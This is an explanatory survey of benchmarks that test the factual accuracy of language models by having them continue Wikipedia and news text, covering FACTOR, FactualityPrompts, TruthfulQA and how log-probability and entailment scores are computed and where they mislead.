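# Testing Factual Accuracy by Having Language Models Continue Wikipedia and News Text

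## What a continuation test measures

A continuation test gives a language model the beginning of a factual text, usually a Wikipedia article or a news report, and measures whether the model continues it with something true. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of this kind called FACTOR. In one item, an article reports that a man named Donne became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. According to the next sentence, he completed his term and "became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985". A false copy changes the year to 1987. The researchers give the model the opening, without a question, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the true and false sentences. Each true sentence has three false copies, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

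The opening text is the *prefix*. The sentence that follows it in the source document is the *original completion*, and an edited, false copy of that sentence is an *altered completion*. Many tests have no altered completions and instead let the model write freely after the prefix. The text it writes is the *continuation*, which researchers check against a *reference source*, a document or collection that they treat as true.

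### How a model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and calculating the probabilities for the next one. The rule for picking is called the decoding method. Suppose the text so far ends with "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in" and the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to 1985, 0.30 to 1986, 0.15 to 1987 and 0.05 to everything else. (The figures are invented, and each year counts as one token.) *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, which here is 1985.

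*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced *nucleus sampling*, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. With p = 0.9, the years 1985 and 1986 reach only 0.80, so the set also includes 1987, which brings the total to 0.95. Dividing by 0.95 rescales the three probabilities to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The model now writes a false year in 47% of draws, even though its most probable token is the true one. A score for free writing therefore depends on both the model and the decoding method.

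Greedy decoding tends to produce poor prose, though it looks like the obvious choice for a test of facts. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave a model with 530 billion parameters a prefix about shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote one sentence about the yearly number of diagnoses and kept repeating it. Under nucleus sampling, it wrote more natural prose but wrongly called oxygen masks a popular treatment.

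Products of many probabilities become extremely small, so researchers work with the *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability. It is zero for a certainty and more negative for less probable text. A continuation of four tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.0625 and a log-probability (with the natural logarithm) of −2.77. A continuation of two tokens with probability 0.4 each has a total probability of 0.16 and a log-probability of −1.83. The second scores higher only because it is shorter. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens gives −0.69 for the first and −0.92 for the second, which reverses the order. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) includes a length-normalised score for the same reason, and FACTOR ranks sentences by their mean log-probability per token.

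*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of minus the mean log-probability, so a lower perplexity means the tokens are more probable on average. The four-token continuation has a perplexity of 2 and the two-token one a perplexity of 2.5. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally probable tokens at every step. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) ran FACTOR by joining each completion to the prefix and taking the sequence with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. For completions of equal length, this gives the same ranking as FACTOR's own rule.

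A model trained only to predict text is a *base model*. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer users, which makes it a *chat model*. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence as the classical way to build a language model. Most early continuation tests were designed for base models.

### Factuality, faithfulness and filling a blank

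Nobody can check a text against all facts, so Lee and colleagues define *factuality* as agreement with a given source of knowledge. Their test, FactualityPrompts, uses only Wikipedia as that source. A statement that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts is *neutral*, whether or not it is true.

*Hallucination* has no single definition in this literature. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent content that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. *UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023) also includes text that conflicts with the user's input or with the model's own earlier output. One measure in FactualityPrompts counts a name as hallucinated if it is missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. Tan and colleagues use a more lenient standard, instructing a second language model to label only statements that are clearly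 false, self-contradictory or impossible. If a model correctly named Donne's school but the article left it out, the FactualityPrompts measure would count an error, but the second model might not. Hallucination rates from different tests can therefore be compared only after checking how each test defines the term.

Faithfulness is separate from factuality and means agreement with a document or instruction in the model's input. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds the year she completed the manuscript. The source does not mention the year, so they class the addition as an extrinsic hallucination, even if it is accurate. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality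 from faithfulness similarly, and Pereira, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, measure the two with different benchmarks. In one, a model must answer questions from memory, and in another, it must write long answers based on supplied documents.

Continuation tests mainly measure factuality, because the reference source is normally not in the model's input. They can also measure consistency with the input, because the prefix is part of that input. For example, one altered version of the Donne sentence replaces "he" with "she". Earlier pronouns in the article may make that version improbable even for a model that has learned nothing about Donne's career.

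In an older kind of factual test, a model fills in a single blank. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the evaluation suite HELM, includes one called WikiFact. It uses templates to turn entries from Wikidata, a structured database of facts, into unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is", which the model should complete with "Paris". The model is marked correct if a right answer is its top prediction or among its top five, depending on the measure. Because some blanks have several right answers, and some answers have several names, WikiFact accepts any listed name of any right answer.

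"Paris" is also a continuation, though a very short one. The two formats differ in how much the test fixes in advance. The WikiFact template allows only a capital, while a model that continues an article about France may write about rivers or wars, or write a sentence with no checkable fact. Muhlgay and colleagues regard blank-filling as a simplified, synthetic setting, and built FACTOR from running text partly because a real sentence often depends on the passage before it.

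### Three ways of scoring

The most direct method is to let the model write and then check the text. The checker can be a person, a program that matches names, another language model, or an *entailment model*, which classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. For long texts, some researchers extract *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They then report *factual precision*, the share of claims that the evidence supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes this procedure. If the Donne sentence yields four claims and only the year is wrong, its factual precision is 0.75.

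Checking free text shows what a model writes under a given decoding method, but gives the researcher little control over which facts come up. Muhlgay and colleagues object that such scores over-represent facts the model produces with high probability and leave rare facts mostly untested. A model can therefore score well by writing only commonplace statements.

In a probability comparison, the researcher instead chooses the fact and writes or generates the false versions. The test measures only how the model ranks the supplied sentences. A model may rank 1985 above 1987 but never mention the appointment when it writes freely. Unlike free writing, this method also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

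The same comparison works for properties other than truth. HELM includes BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should give a higher log-probability per token to "Craig explored that grocery store" than to the same sentence ending in "stores". HELM also scores models on the probability they assign to whole Wikipedia articles, without comparing each article to an altered version. A good score there reflects grammar and style as well as facts. When two sentences differ only in a year, a gap between their probabilities comes mostly from the year.

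The remaining method is to ask the model for a judgment. Liang and colleagues, whose test uses Chinese news, do this in two ways. Their discriminative evaluation gives the model one continuation and asks whether it contains a hallucination. Their selective evaluation gives it one continuation with hallucinations and one without, and asks it to pick the one without. Both methods measure the model's answer about a text, which depends on how well the model follows the instruction as well as on what it has learned about the subject. Liang and colleagues consider flagging the harder task because the model has no second version for comparison. They also warn that a weak model may guess from the worked examples in its instructions. Success at flagging does not guarantee accurate writing, since a model can mark a wrong date as an error and still produce a similar one when generating its own text.

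### Why researchers use continuations

FactualityPrompts took its design from research on offensive language. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each in half. To imitate applications such as autocomplete, they had five language models continue each first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and used a commercial classifier to score the results for toxicity. Even non-toxic prefixes could lead to toxic text, with a 44% to 60% chance, depending on the model, of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Lee and colleagues kept this design but replaced the toxic and non-toxic prefixes with false and true ones. They also needed a reference source to check the continuations against, because truth can't be judged from the continuation alone, as toxicity can.

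The format suits base models because they are trained to continue text. Liang and colleagues note that it requires little understanding of instructions, so a low score is less likely to mean that the model misunderstood the request. The format is also closer than a quiz to the tasks people give language models, such as drafting an article.

The source document also supplies one continuation that the researcher can take as true without hiring anyone to write it. Tan and colleagues use this in both training and testing. They cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens, have a model write the next chunk, and give their judge the original chunk as its main reference. The reward is 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The original text is a useful reference only if it is accurate. If it appeared before the model's *training cutoff*, the date when its training data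 ends, the model may have memorised it.

The central difficulty is that the original completion is only one of many true continuations. After the sentence about the Cook Islands, a model could truthfully write about Donne's family, his education or the islands themselves. Tan and colleagues state that an exact match with the original is neither expected nor always desirable. Measures that reward a match can therefore give a true continuation a low score. *KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scores completions of articles partly with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap in wording with a human text, and a true sentence on another subject overlaps very little. It reduces the problem by using only narrative texts, where an event naturally comes next. It also compares what a model writes freely with what the same model writes when it has the relevant knowledge in its input.

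Muhlgay and colleagues measured how often a model writing freely fails to address the fact being tested. They gave two models, GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B, the prefix and the original completion up to the point where an altered version differs. If the altered version had Donne decline the post, for example, the model would continue from "After completing his term, he". Human annotators then labelled each continuation as true, false or neutral with respect to the fact. Even with the start of the sentence supplied, 59.5% of GPT-J's continuations and 54.3% of OPT-66B's were neutral.

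The main benchmarks handle this difficulty differently, through the text they start from and the unit they score.

| Benchmark | Year | Source text | Unit scored | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactualityPrompts, Lee and colleagues | 2022 | True and false statements linked to Wikipedia articles | Names; whole continuations | Name matching and an entailment model |
| WikiFact, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* | 2022 | Wikidata facts in sentence templates | The missing answer | Match with any accepted answer |
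| FACTOR, Muhlgay and colleagues | 2023 | Wikipedia, Reuters news, expert questions and answers | One completion, usually a sentence | Mean log-probability against three altered completions |
| KoLA (knowledge-creating tasks), Yu and colleagues | 2023 | Narrative Wikipedia articles, recent news and fiction | Whole continuation | Overlap with the human text; comparison with the model's own informed version |
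| UHGEval, Liang and colleagues | 2023 | Chinese news from 2015 to 2017 | Keywords, sentences or whole continuations | Similarity to the article; picking; flagging |

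## Free continuations checked against Wikipedia

FactualityPrompts is the earliest free-writing test in the table. Lee and colleagues included both true and false prefixes because people do not always give a language model accurate text to continue.

### From a claim to a score

The prefixes come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset for automated fact-checking. Annotators turned sentences from Wikipedia introductions into short claims, each with a single piece of information. They also wrote altered versions, for example by negating a claim or replacing one person or place with another. Annotators who had not seen the source sentence then searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 of the 185,445 claims and found four wrong labels.

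FactualityPrompts uses 8,000 supported claims as true prefixes and 8,000 refuted claims as false ones. Lee and colleagues left out claims too short to give a model any context. They give FEVER's validation set as the source, but Thorne and colleagues list only 3,333 claims of each kind there, so some prefixes must come from other parts of the dataset. One true prefix is "San Francisco was first colonized by Spanish colonists", and a false one is "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom". Each prefix is a single claim of about ten tokens rather than the opening of a Wikipedia article, so the model has to infer the subject and the kind of text to write from one sentence.

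The model continues each prefix for up to 150 tokens, using greedy decoding or nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. A filter then removes text with nothing to check: questions, sentences containing "I", "we" or "us", and sentences without a *named entity* (a specific person, place, organisation, date or similar item). The named-entity rule is crude. After the false prefix "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", the largest model under greedy decoding wrote that eating too much red meat, sugar or fat also prevents cancer. The rule excludes these false and potentially harmful sentences because they contain no named entity.

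The remaining text needs evidence. FEVER already links each claim to a Wikipedia article, which spares the researchers an automatic search that might return the wrong one. From that article, a program selects the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the continuation, and a neural network selects the one closest in meaning. The whole article serves for the first score and the selected sentences for the second:

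named-entity error = named entities absent from the article ÷ all named entities the model wrote

entailment ratio = continuations that the evidence entails ÷ all continuations

The named-entity error allows partial matches, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". For the entailment ratio, an entailment model compares the continuation with the selected sentences. Only continuations labeled "supported" count as successes, so neutral and contradicted ones both fail.

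An invented example shows how the scores work. A Wikipedia article says that the botanist Mary Holt was born in Perth, studied in Edinburgh and worked in Kenya. She also taught in Leeds, but the article omits this. Given the prefix "Mary Holt was a botanist", a model writes three sentences.

| Sentence | True? | Entities absent from the article | Entailment verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt was born in Edinburgh. | No | None | Contradicted |
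| She later taught in Leeds. | Yes | Leeds | Neutral |
| She also worked in Kenya. | Yes | None | Supported |

One of the continuation's four named entities (Holt, Edinburgh, Leeds and Kenya) is absent from the article, so the named-entity error is 25%. The absent entity comes from a true sentence. The false sentence adds no error because the article mentions Edinburgh in a different context.

The entailment ratio is one third if each sentence counts as a separate continuation, and zero if the three sentences count as one, because the evidence does not support all of them together. Lee and colleagues define the ratio over whole generations, while *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which reused the benchmark, describes it as a share of sentences. Neither score matches the share of sentences that are true, which is two thirds. Later methods that score each claim separately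 come closer to it.

Lee and colleagues found two notable kinds of error in the largest model's greedy text. One was mixing up similar names, which the named-entity error is better at catching. In a passage about the film *The Best of Me*, the model credited the original novel to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. An article about the film has no reason to mention Forman, so her name would count as an error.

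### Larger models made fewer errors

Lee and colleagues tested five models, ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The results below are for nucleus sampling and describe models from 2022 or earlier.

| Parameters | Named-entity error, true prefixes | Named-entity error, false prefixes | Entailment ratio, true prefixes | Entailment ratio, false prefixes |
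|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.69% | 67.71% | 0.94% | 0.76% |
| 357 million | 56.70% | 60.80% | 2.01% | 1.42% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.42% | 56.82% | 2.93% | 2.04% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.59% | 47.49% | 7.07% | 3.57% |
| 530 billion | 33.30% | 40.49% | 11.80% | 7.25% |

Both scores improved with each increase in model size. When the largest model continued true prefixes, two thirds of the entities it wrote appeared in the relevant Wikipedia article, but the evidence entailed fewer than one in eight of its continuations.

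The scores differ mainly because an entity passes if it appears anywhere in the article, whatever the model wrote about it, while a continuation passes only if the evidence supports everything in it. A single unsupported detail can make a continuation neutral. The evidence is also only one or two sentences selected from the article, so it can't cover three true statements whose support lies in three different parts. The entailment ratio of 11.80% is therefore not the share of continuations that were true, and the other 88.20% were not all false.

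Greedy decoding gave better scores than nucleus sampling. For the largest model, it lowered the named-entity error after true prefixes to 20.85% and raised the entailment ratio to 31.94%. Some of this improvement is probably real, because nucleus sampling sometimes picks a less probable name or date, but repetition can also improve the scores. After the true prefix "Cara Delevingne had a role in a film", the largest model kept repeating the same sentence. Wikipedia supports that sentence and the article contains her name, so the continuation can pass both tests without adding information. The same paper proposes a decoding method and training changes that aim for fewer errors with less repetition.

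### How well the scores match human judgment

To validate the scores, Lee and colleagues had two crowd workers and one expert, who was also an author of the paper, check 200 continuations against Wikipedia. Each annotator marked a continuation 1 if they found supporting evidence and 0 if they did not. The expert's labels had a correlation of 0.81 with the entailment score and −0.77 with the named-entity error. The second correlation should be negative because a higher error should mean a less factual text. For the majority vote of all three annotators, the correlations were only 0.47 and −0.46.

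The majority vote includes the expert's label, so it differs from the expert only where both crowd workers disagreed with the expert. The lower correlations imply that this happened on a fair number of continuations. The workers may have been careless, since the task is slow and requires close reading. The expert, who knew the project, may also have applied a standard of support closer to the one built into the scores. A second expert from outside the project could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

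The high correlations indicate that continuations with better scores are more likely to have support in Wikipedia, which makes the scores useful for comparing models. They do not show that the percentages themselves are accurate, because the correlations would be the same if every entailment score were halved. They also do not test truth beyond Wikipedia, because annotators gave a 0 to any statement without support there, even a true one.

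Chang and colleagues cite only the correlations of about 0.8 when they use the benchmark to compare decoding methods. They also had two crowd workers rate each continuation of 100 true prefixes and justify their factuality ratings. The workers rated text from the combined method as more factual than text from ordinary nucleus sampling in 35.5% of comparisons and less factual in 21.5%, with ties in the rest, which agrees with the automatic scores. The agreement was weaker when Chang and colleagues added their own method to an existing one called contrastive decoding. The automatic scores improved markedly, but the workers rated the new text as more factual in 23.5% of comparisons and less factual in 23%.

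### False prefixes and imitation

False prefixes led to more errors than true ones at every model size. Under nucleus sampling, the gap in named-entity error grew from about 4 percentage points for the smallest model to about 7 for the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at recognising whether a prefix is factual and at imitating it.

Some examples fit this explanation. After the claim that *Modern Family* is a Dutch sitcom, the largest model wrote that the Dutch company Talpa produced it. After the claim that Michael Jordan was inactive in the 1980s and 90s, it wrote that the Chicago Bulls were inactive too. In another case, the model contradicted the prefix. After the claim that obesity and endometrial cancer are unrelated, it wrote that obesity is a risk factor, then that it is not, before producing what looks like an online quiz.

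A model might continue false text with more false statements even if it has learned all the relevant facts. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes language modelling as training a system to imitate what people would write in a given context. If false statements tend to occur together, a model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to further false statements after the first.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, express this idea in a small mathematical model. Each training text names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, such as a country and its capital. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from a set of |A| attributes. For a model that knows the facts but ignores the first statement, the probability that the second attribute is correct is

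P(correct) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|

With ρ = 0.8 and 100 possible attributes (figures chosen here for illustration), this gives a probability of 0.802. A model that also checks the first statement can predict better. If the first attribute is false, the text must be of the random kind, and the probability that the second is correct is 0.01. If the first attribute is true, the text is almost certainly of the correct kind, and the probability rises to about 0.998. Both predictions are the best possible and use the same knowledge, but a factuality test would give the model an almost perfect score after a true prefix and a score near zero after a false one.

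Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether falsehoods cluster in real text, using news articles in which annotators had labelled every event mention. The chance that two mentions from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" was 0.09%, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. This is only indirect evidence, because the labels apply to events and not to whole statements. For example, an article that correctly reports that a concert was cancelled still mentions an event that never took place. More directly, the researchers found that false prefixes bias pretrained language models' later predictions.

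The FactualityPrompts results partly test the imitation argument. As expected under that argument, all five models had a higher named-entity error after false prefixes than after true ones, with both decoding methods. The evidence that this gap grows with model size is less consistent. Under greedy decoding, the gap was 5.7, 3.8, 5.2, 4.2 and 7.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Imitation also cannot have been the main influence on the scores, because larger models would then have done worse after false prefixes, but their error fell from 67.71% to 40.49%. The largest model did about as well after a false prefix as the 8.3-billion-parameter model did after a true one.

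Part of the gap may come from true statements. After the prefix about a Dutch sitcom, a model could write something true about Dutch television, but the names in it would not appear in the article on *Modern Family*. The two sets of prefixes also contain different claims rather than true and false versions of the same claims, so some of the difference may come from their subjects.

Another possible cause is that models copy what they have just read. Liu and Chu (2026) tested this in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* by putting a statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about Tokyo and measuring how much the statement's mean log-probability as an answer increased. Even false statements became more probable, but in the four model families tested at several sizes, this effect shrank as the models grew, while the statement's influence on other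 answers increased. A gap that widens with size is therefore unlikely to come from literal copying, though a false prefix could still affect what else the model writes.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tried to separate knowledge from imitation by looking inside the model. They gave models worked examples with either correct or incorrect answers and decoded a prediction from each layer of the network. In the early layers, the predictions were similar in both conditions. Beyond a certain layer, accuracy after incorrect examples progressively fell, so the models' final answers were less accurate than the predictions decoded from some earlier layers. The researchers traced part of this decline to components in late layers that copy false information from the examples, and removing those components reduced it.

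The strength of imitation also depends on the model and the situation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that GPT-4 became much less consistently truthful after a series of untruthful answers, while other models hardly changed, and proposed that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. Other models often resist a false statement. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an unmodified model held on to a false fact from its prompt in only 0.6% of conversations that challenged the fact.

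Models seem to make fewer factual errors when a prompt asks for the fact. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters answered incorrectly on 29 of 125 prompts that asserted a falsehood and then asked for the correct fact. This error rate was substantially lower than the model's rate on an earlier benchmark, reportedly because every new prompt implicitly invited a correction. The prompts in FactualityPrompts contain no such invitation, so a model that continues a false prefix with another falsehood may still be able to answer a direct question correctly. Scores after true prefixes are better evidence of what a model has learned, because scores after false prefixes also depend on how the model treats unreliable text.

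### Why larger models did worse on TruthfulQA

A year before FactualityPrompts, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) had reported the opposite result for model size. It tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one in the same family a sixtieth of its size. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave the answer "You smash a mirror," while the largest version's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

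Lin and colleagues call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is highly probable given the model's training data. A model that predicts this data better should give more of these answers, but make fewer errors that come from incomplete learning, such as mistakes in multiplication.

Lee and colleagues reconcile the two results by arguing that TruthfulQA tests conceptual knowledge, while FactualityPrompts tests factual knowledge, which large models can recall well if they have seen enough text. This distinction is only approximate, since TruthfulQA also includes factual questions, such as which relatives people may not marry in California.

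In a control experiment, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia or common-sense questions of the same form. In every model family, larger models did better on these, which suggests that the trend reversed on the original questions because they were chosen to have a popular wrong answer. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia introductions and were not selected for common misconceptions, so a model that predicts its training text more accurately will usually also be more factual on them.

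Experiments on models trained with contradictory data are consistent with this. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct completion when the alternatives covered the full range of possible errors. When the false data followed a single coherent rule, models of every size tested failed to filter it out. A superstition resembles such a rule because many texts repeat it in the same form, whereas the wrong author for a novel is more often an isolated mistake.

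The scoring rules also differ. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids any false statement, so "No comment" passes. This favours small models that give vague or irrelevant answers, whereas a neutral continuation would count as a failure under the entailment ratio in FactualityPrompts. However, this difference does not fully explain why larger models scored worse on TruthfulQA. They also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models cannot avoid the question because the score compares the probabilities of fixed true and false answers. GPT-Neo/J with 6 billion parameters scored 12% below the version with 125 million.

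Lin and colleagues also selected their questions in a way that would lower the score of the largest GPT-3 even if size had no general effect. They tested their first drafts on that model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 questions. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that larger models also score lower in the GPT-J, GPT-2 and T5 families, which were not used in the filtering.

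## Choosing between a true sentence and altered copies

Larger models did better on FactualityPrompts but worse on TruthfulQA, partly because the two tests cover different facts. In a free-writing test, the facts covered also depend on what the model mentions. Suppose a model writes 100 continuations of articles about judges. In 95 of them it gives the judge's nationality, always correctly. In the other five it gives the year of an appointment and is wrong four times. Its score would be 96%, although it is usually wrong about appointment years.

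FACTOR tests facts chosen in advance, so a person's appointment to a post counts as much as their nationality, even if the model would rarely mention the appointment. Muhlgay and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2023 and published it in March 2024 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### Building the altered completions

A program selects one sentence from each document as the original completion, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. All the text before that sentence becomes the prefix. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, then writes the altered completions. Each should be false, grammatical and close to the original in wording, so that it can't be identified by style alone. Ideally, it should also be self-consistent. If an altered sentence says a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, a reader can reject it without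 knowing anything about them.

The alterations follow five error types, which Muhlgay and colleagues took from a 2021 classification of errors in machine-written summaries. The table shows how each type would change the sentence about Donne and how common that type was in the samples the researchers checked by hand.

| Error type | Change to the Donne sentence | Wikipedia | News | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
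| Entity | He became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands | 42.8% | 48.0% | 38.8% |
| Predicate | He "declined the position of" Chief Justice | 25.4% | 31.3% | 47.1% |
| Circumstance | The year is 1987 | 24.2% | 16.0% | 7.1% |
| Coreference | "He" becomes "she" | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Link | "After completing his term" becomes "before" | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.2% |

Language software first determines which types of error suit a sentence. A coreference error needs a pronoun, for example, and a link error needs a word that expresses time or cause. InstructGPT then receives a separate prompt, with worked examples, for each suitable type. It must state its planned edit before it writes the altered sentence, which encourages small changes. Some of the worked examples are poor. One changes the Pet Shop Boys from a "known" band to an "unfamiliar" one, and another contains the ungrammatical phrase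 "resulting a population decline".

Two filters remove unsuitable candidates. One uses an entailment model to compare the original completion with the altered one, each preceded by the last part of the prefix. The altered completion stays only if the model gives a probability above 0.6 that the two texts contradict each other. For coreference errors, this threshold removed 87.5% of the candidates, so the researchers lowered it to 0.3, which still removed 75%.

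The other filter checks fluency with GPT-2 Small, a much weaker model than InstructGPT. An altered completion passes if

mean log-probability of the altered completion > mean log-probability of the original − 0.2

A difference of 0.2 makes each token about 18% less probable on average. Over 20 tokens, this compounds to a factor of about 55, so the filter still admits sentences much less probable than the original. GPT-2 Small also scores the sentences without the prefix, so it cannot detect a copy that reads well alone but clashes with the article. The filter also removes many of the copies that GPT-2 Small would most easily reject, which probably makes the benchmark harder for GPT-2 Small, one of the models the researchers tested.

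The thresholds for the entailment and fluency filters were set using 40 hand-labelled samples. At the chosen settings, 96% of the candidates that passed the entailment filter really were contradictory, but only 78% of those that passed the fluency filter were acceptable. From the remaining candidates, the program selects three for each item, with different error types where possible.

Muhlgay and colleagues applied the procedure to Wikipedia articles, Reuters news and ExpertQA, a collection of specialist questions with long answers in fields such as medicine and law. They included ExpertQA because it covers rare facts. AI21 Labs, the company behind the research, released the three datasets with a scoring script. The researchers checked the quality of each dataset by examining all three altered completions in a sample of its items.

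| Dataset | Items | Altered completions checked | False, as intended | Fluent | Self-consistent | Mean edit distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2,994 | 414 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 2.3 |
| News | 1,036 | 300 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 2.1 |
| Expert | 236 | 240 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 83.8% | 4.0 |

### Mean or total log-probability

The tested model receives the prefix with each of the four completions separately. It is correct on an item if it gives the original completion the highest mean log-probability per token, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

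Dividing by length can change the winner. In the predicate error above, "declined the position of" replaces "became". Count every word and punctuation mark as one token, and suppose that "became" has a log-probability of −1.5. The four replacement tokens have −4.0, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, a total of −4.8, and all other tokens keep their values. (The figures are invented.)

| Completion | Tokens | Total log-probability | Mean log-probability |
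|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with "became" | 16 | −32.0 | −2.00 |
| Altered, with "declined the position of" | 19 | −35.3 | −1.86 |

The original has the higher total log-probability, which makes it about 27 times as probable as the altered version under the model. The altered version has the higher mean because it adds three tokens, "the position of", that are easy to predict after "declined". In general, an edit that adds k tokens and lowers the total by d raises the mean if d ÷ k is smaller than the original's average negative log-probability per token. Here d ÷ k is 3.3 ÷ 3, or 1.1, and the original's average is 2.0.

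Totals have the opposite bias, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that they may often select the shortest answer. EleutherAI, which maintains a widely used evaluation program, describes two other options in its blog post *multiple choice normalization*. Researchers can divide the total by the number of bytes or subtract the completion's log-probability without the prompt. In FACTOR, this subtraction would show how much the article raises the probability of a completion and discount sentences that are probable after almost any text.

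EleutherAI avoids the per-token mean because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models could assign identical probabilities to every text and still get different scores. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, rejects this objection because the score only has to rank the answers for one model at a time, and a single model always splits text the same way. But the split can affect that ranking too. If an edit replaces a common name with a rare one, one model may split the rare name into two tokens and another into five. The extra pieces are often easy to predict once the name has begun, which can raise the altered sentence's mean.

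The choice between dividing by characters and dividing by tokens matters more on some benchmarks than on others. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often worked better on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA, though not with every method. *OLMES* reports that the difference is minor when the answers are fairly long or similar in length. FACTOR's completions are usually both, since each is a full sentence with a small edit. Replacing one year with another, for example, normally leaves the length unchanged. The choice can matter more on the expert dataset because its edits are larger and nearly half of them change the verb.

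### Rejecting a sentence without knowing the fact

In the Wikipedia sample, 2.4% of the altered completions were not false. If a model gives one of these the highest score, the benchmark counts an error, which may be wrong. Each item has three altered completions, so if these cases are spread randomly, about 7% of items contain at least one (1 − 0.976³).

Other flaws help the model. In the same sample, 6.0% of the altered completions were not fluent and 12.6% were not self-consistent, so a model could reject them on grammar or logic alone. To see how much this could add to a score, imagine a model that knows no facts. It rejects every flawed copy and guesses among the sentences that remain. If p is the share of altered completions without such flaws, and the flaws fall at random, its expected score is

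(1 − (1 − p)⁴) ÷ 4p

If no copy has flaws, p is 1 and the score is 25%. The worst case is that no copy has both flaws, which lowers p to 0.814 and raises the score to 30.7%. The best model in the original study scored 58.0% on Wikipedia, so the flaws that annotators noticed can explain only a small part of its lead over guessing.

However, annotators may miss cues that a model can use. The original completion comes from a published text, and InstructGPT produced every alternative by editing it. Edited sentences might contain slightly unusual word combinations that lower their probability whether or not the model has learned the fact.

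Each HellaSwag item has one real ending and three written by an early GPT model, and researchers often score it with the same mean log-probability as FACTOR. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for flaws in about 10,000 items. It found grammatical errors or typos among the false endings in 68.6% of items, but in only 24.1% of the real endings. When the researchers deleted the opening text or replaced it with meaningless filler, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. In 18% of items, all ten models they tested chose the real ending without the opening text. A small Llama model was also right more often when the real ending was the longest (72%) than when it was not (59%).

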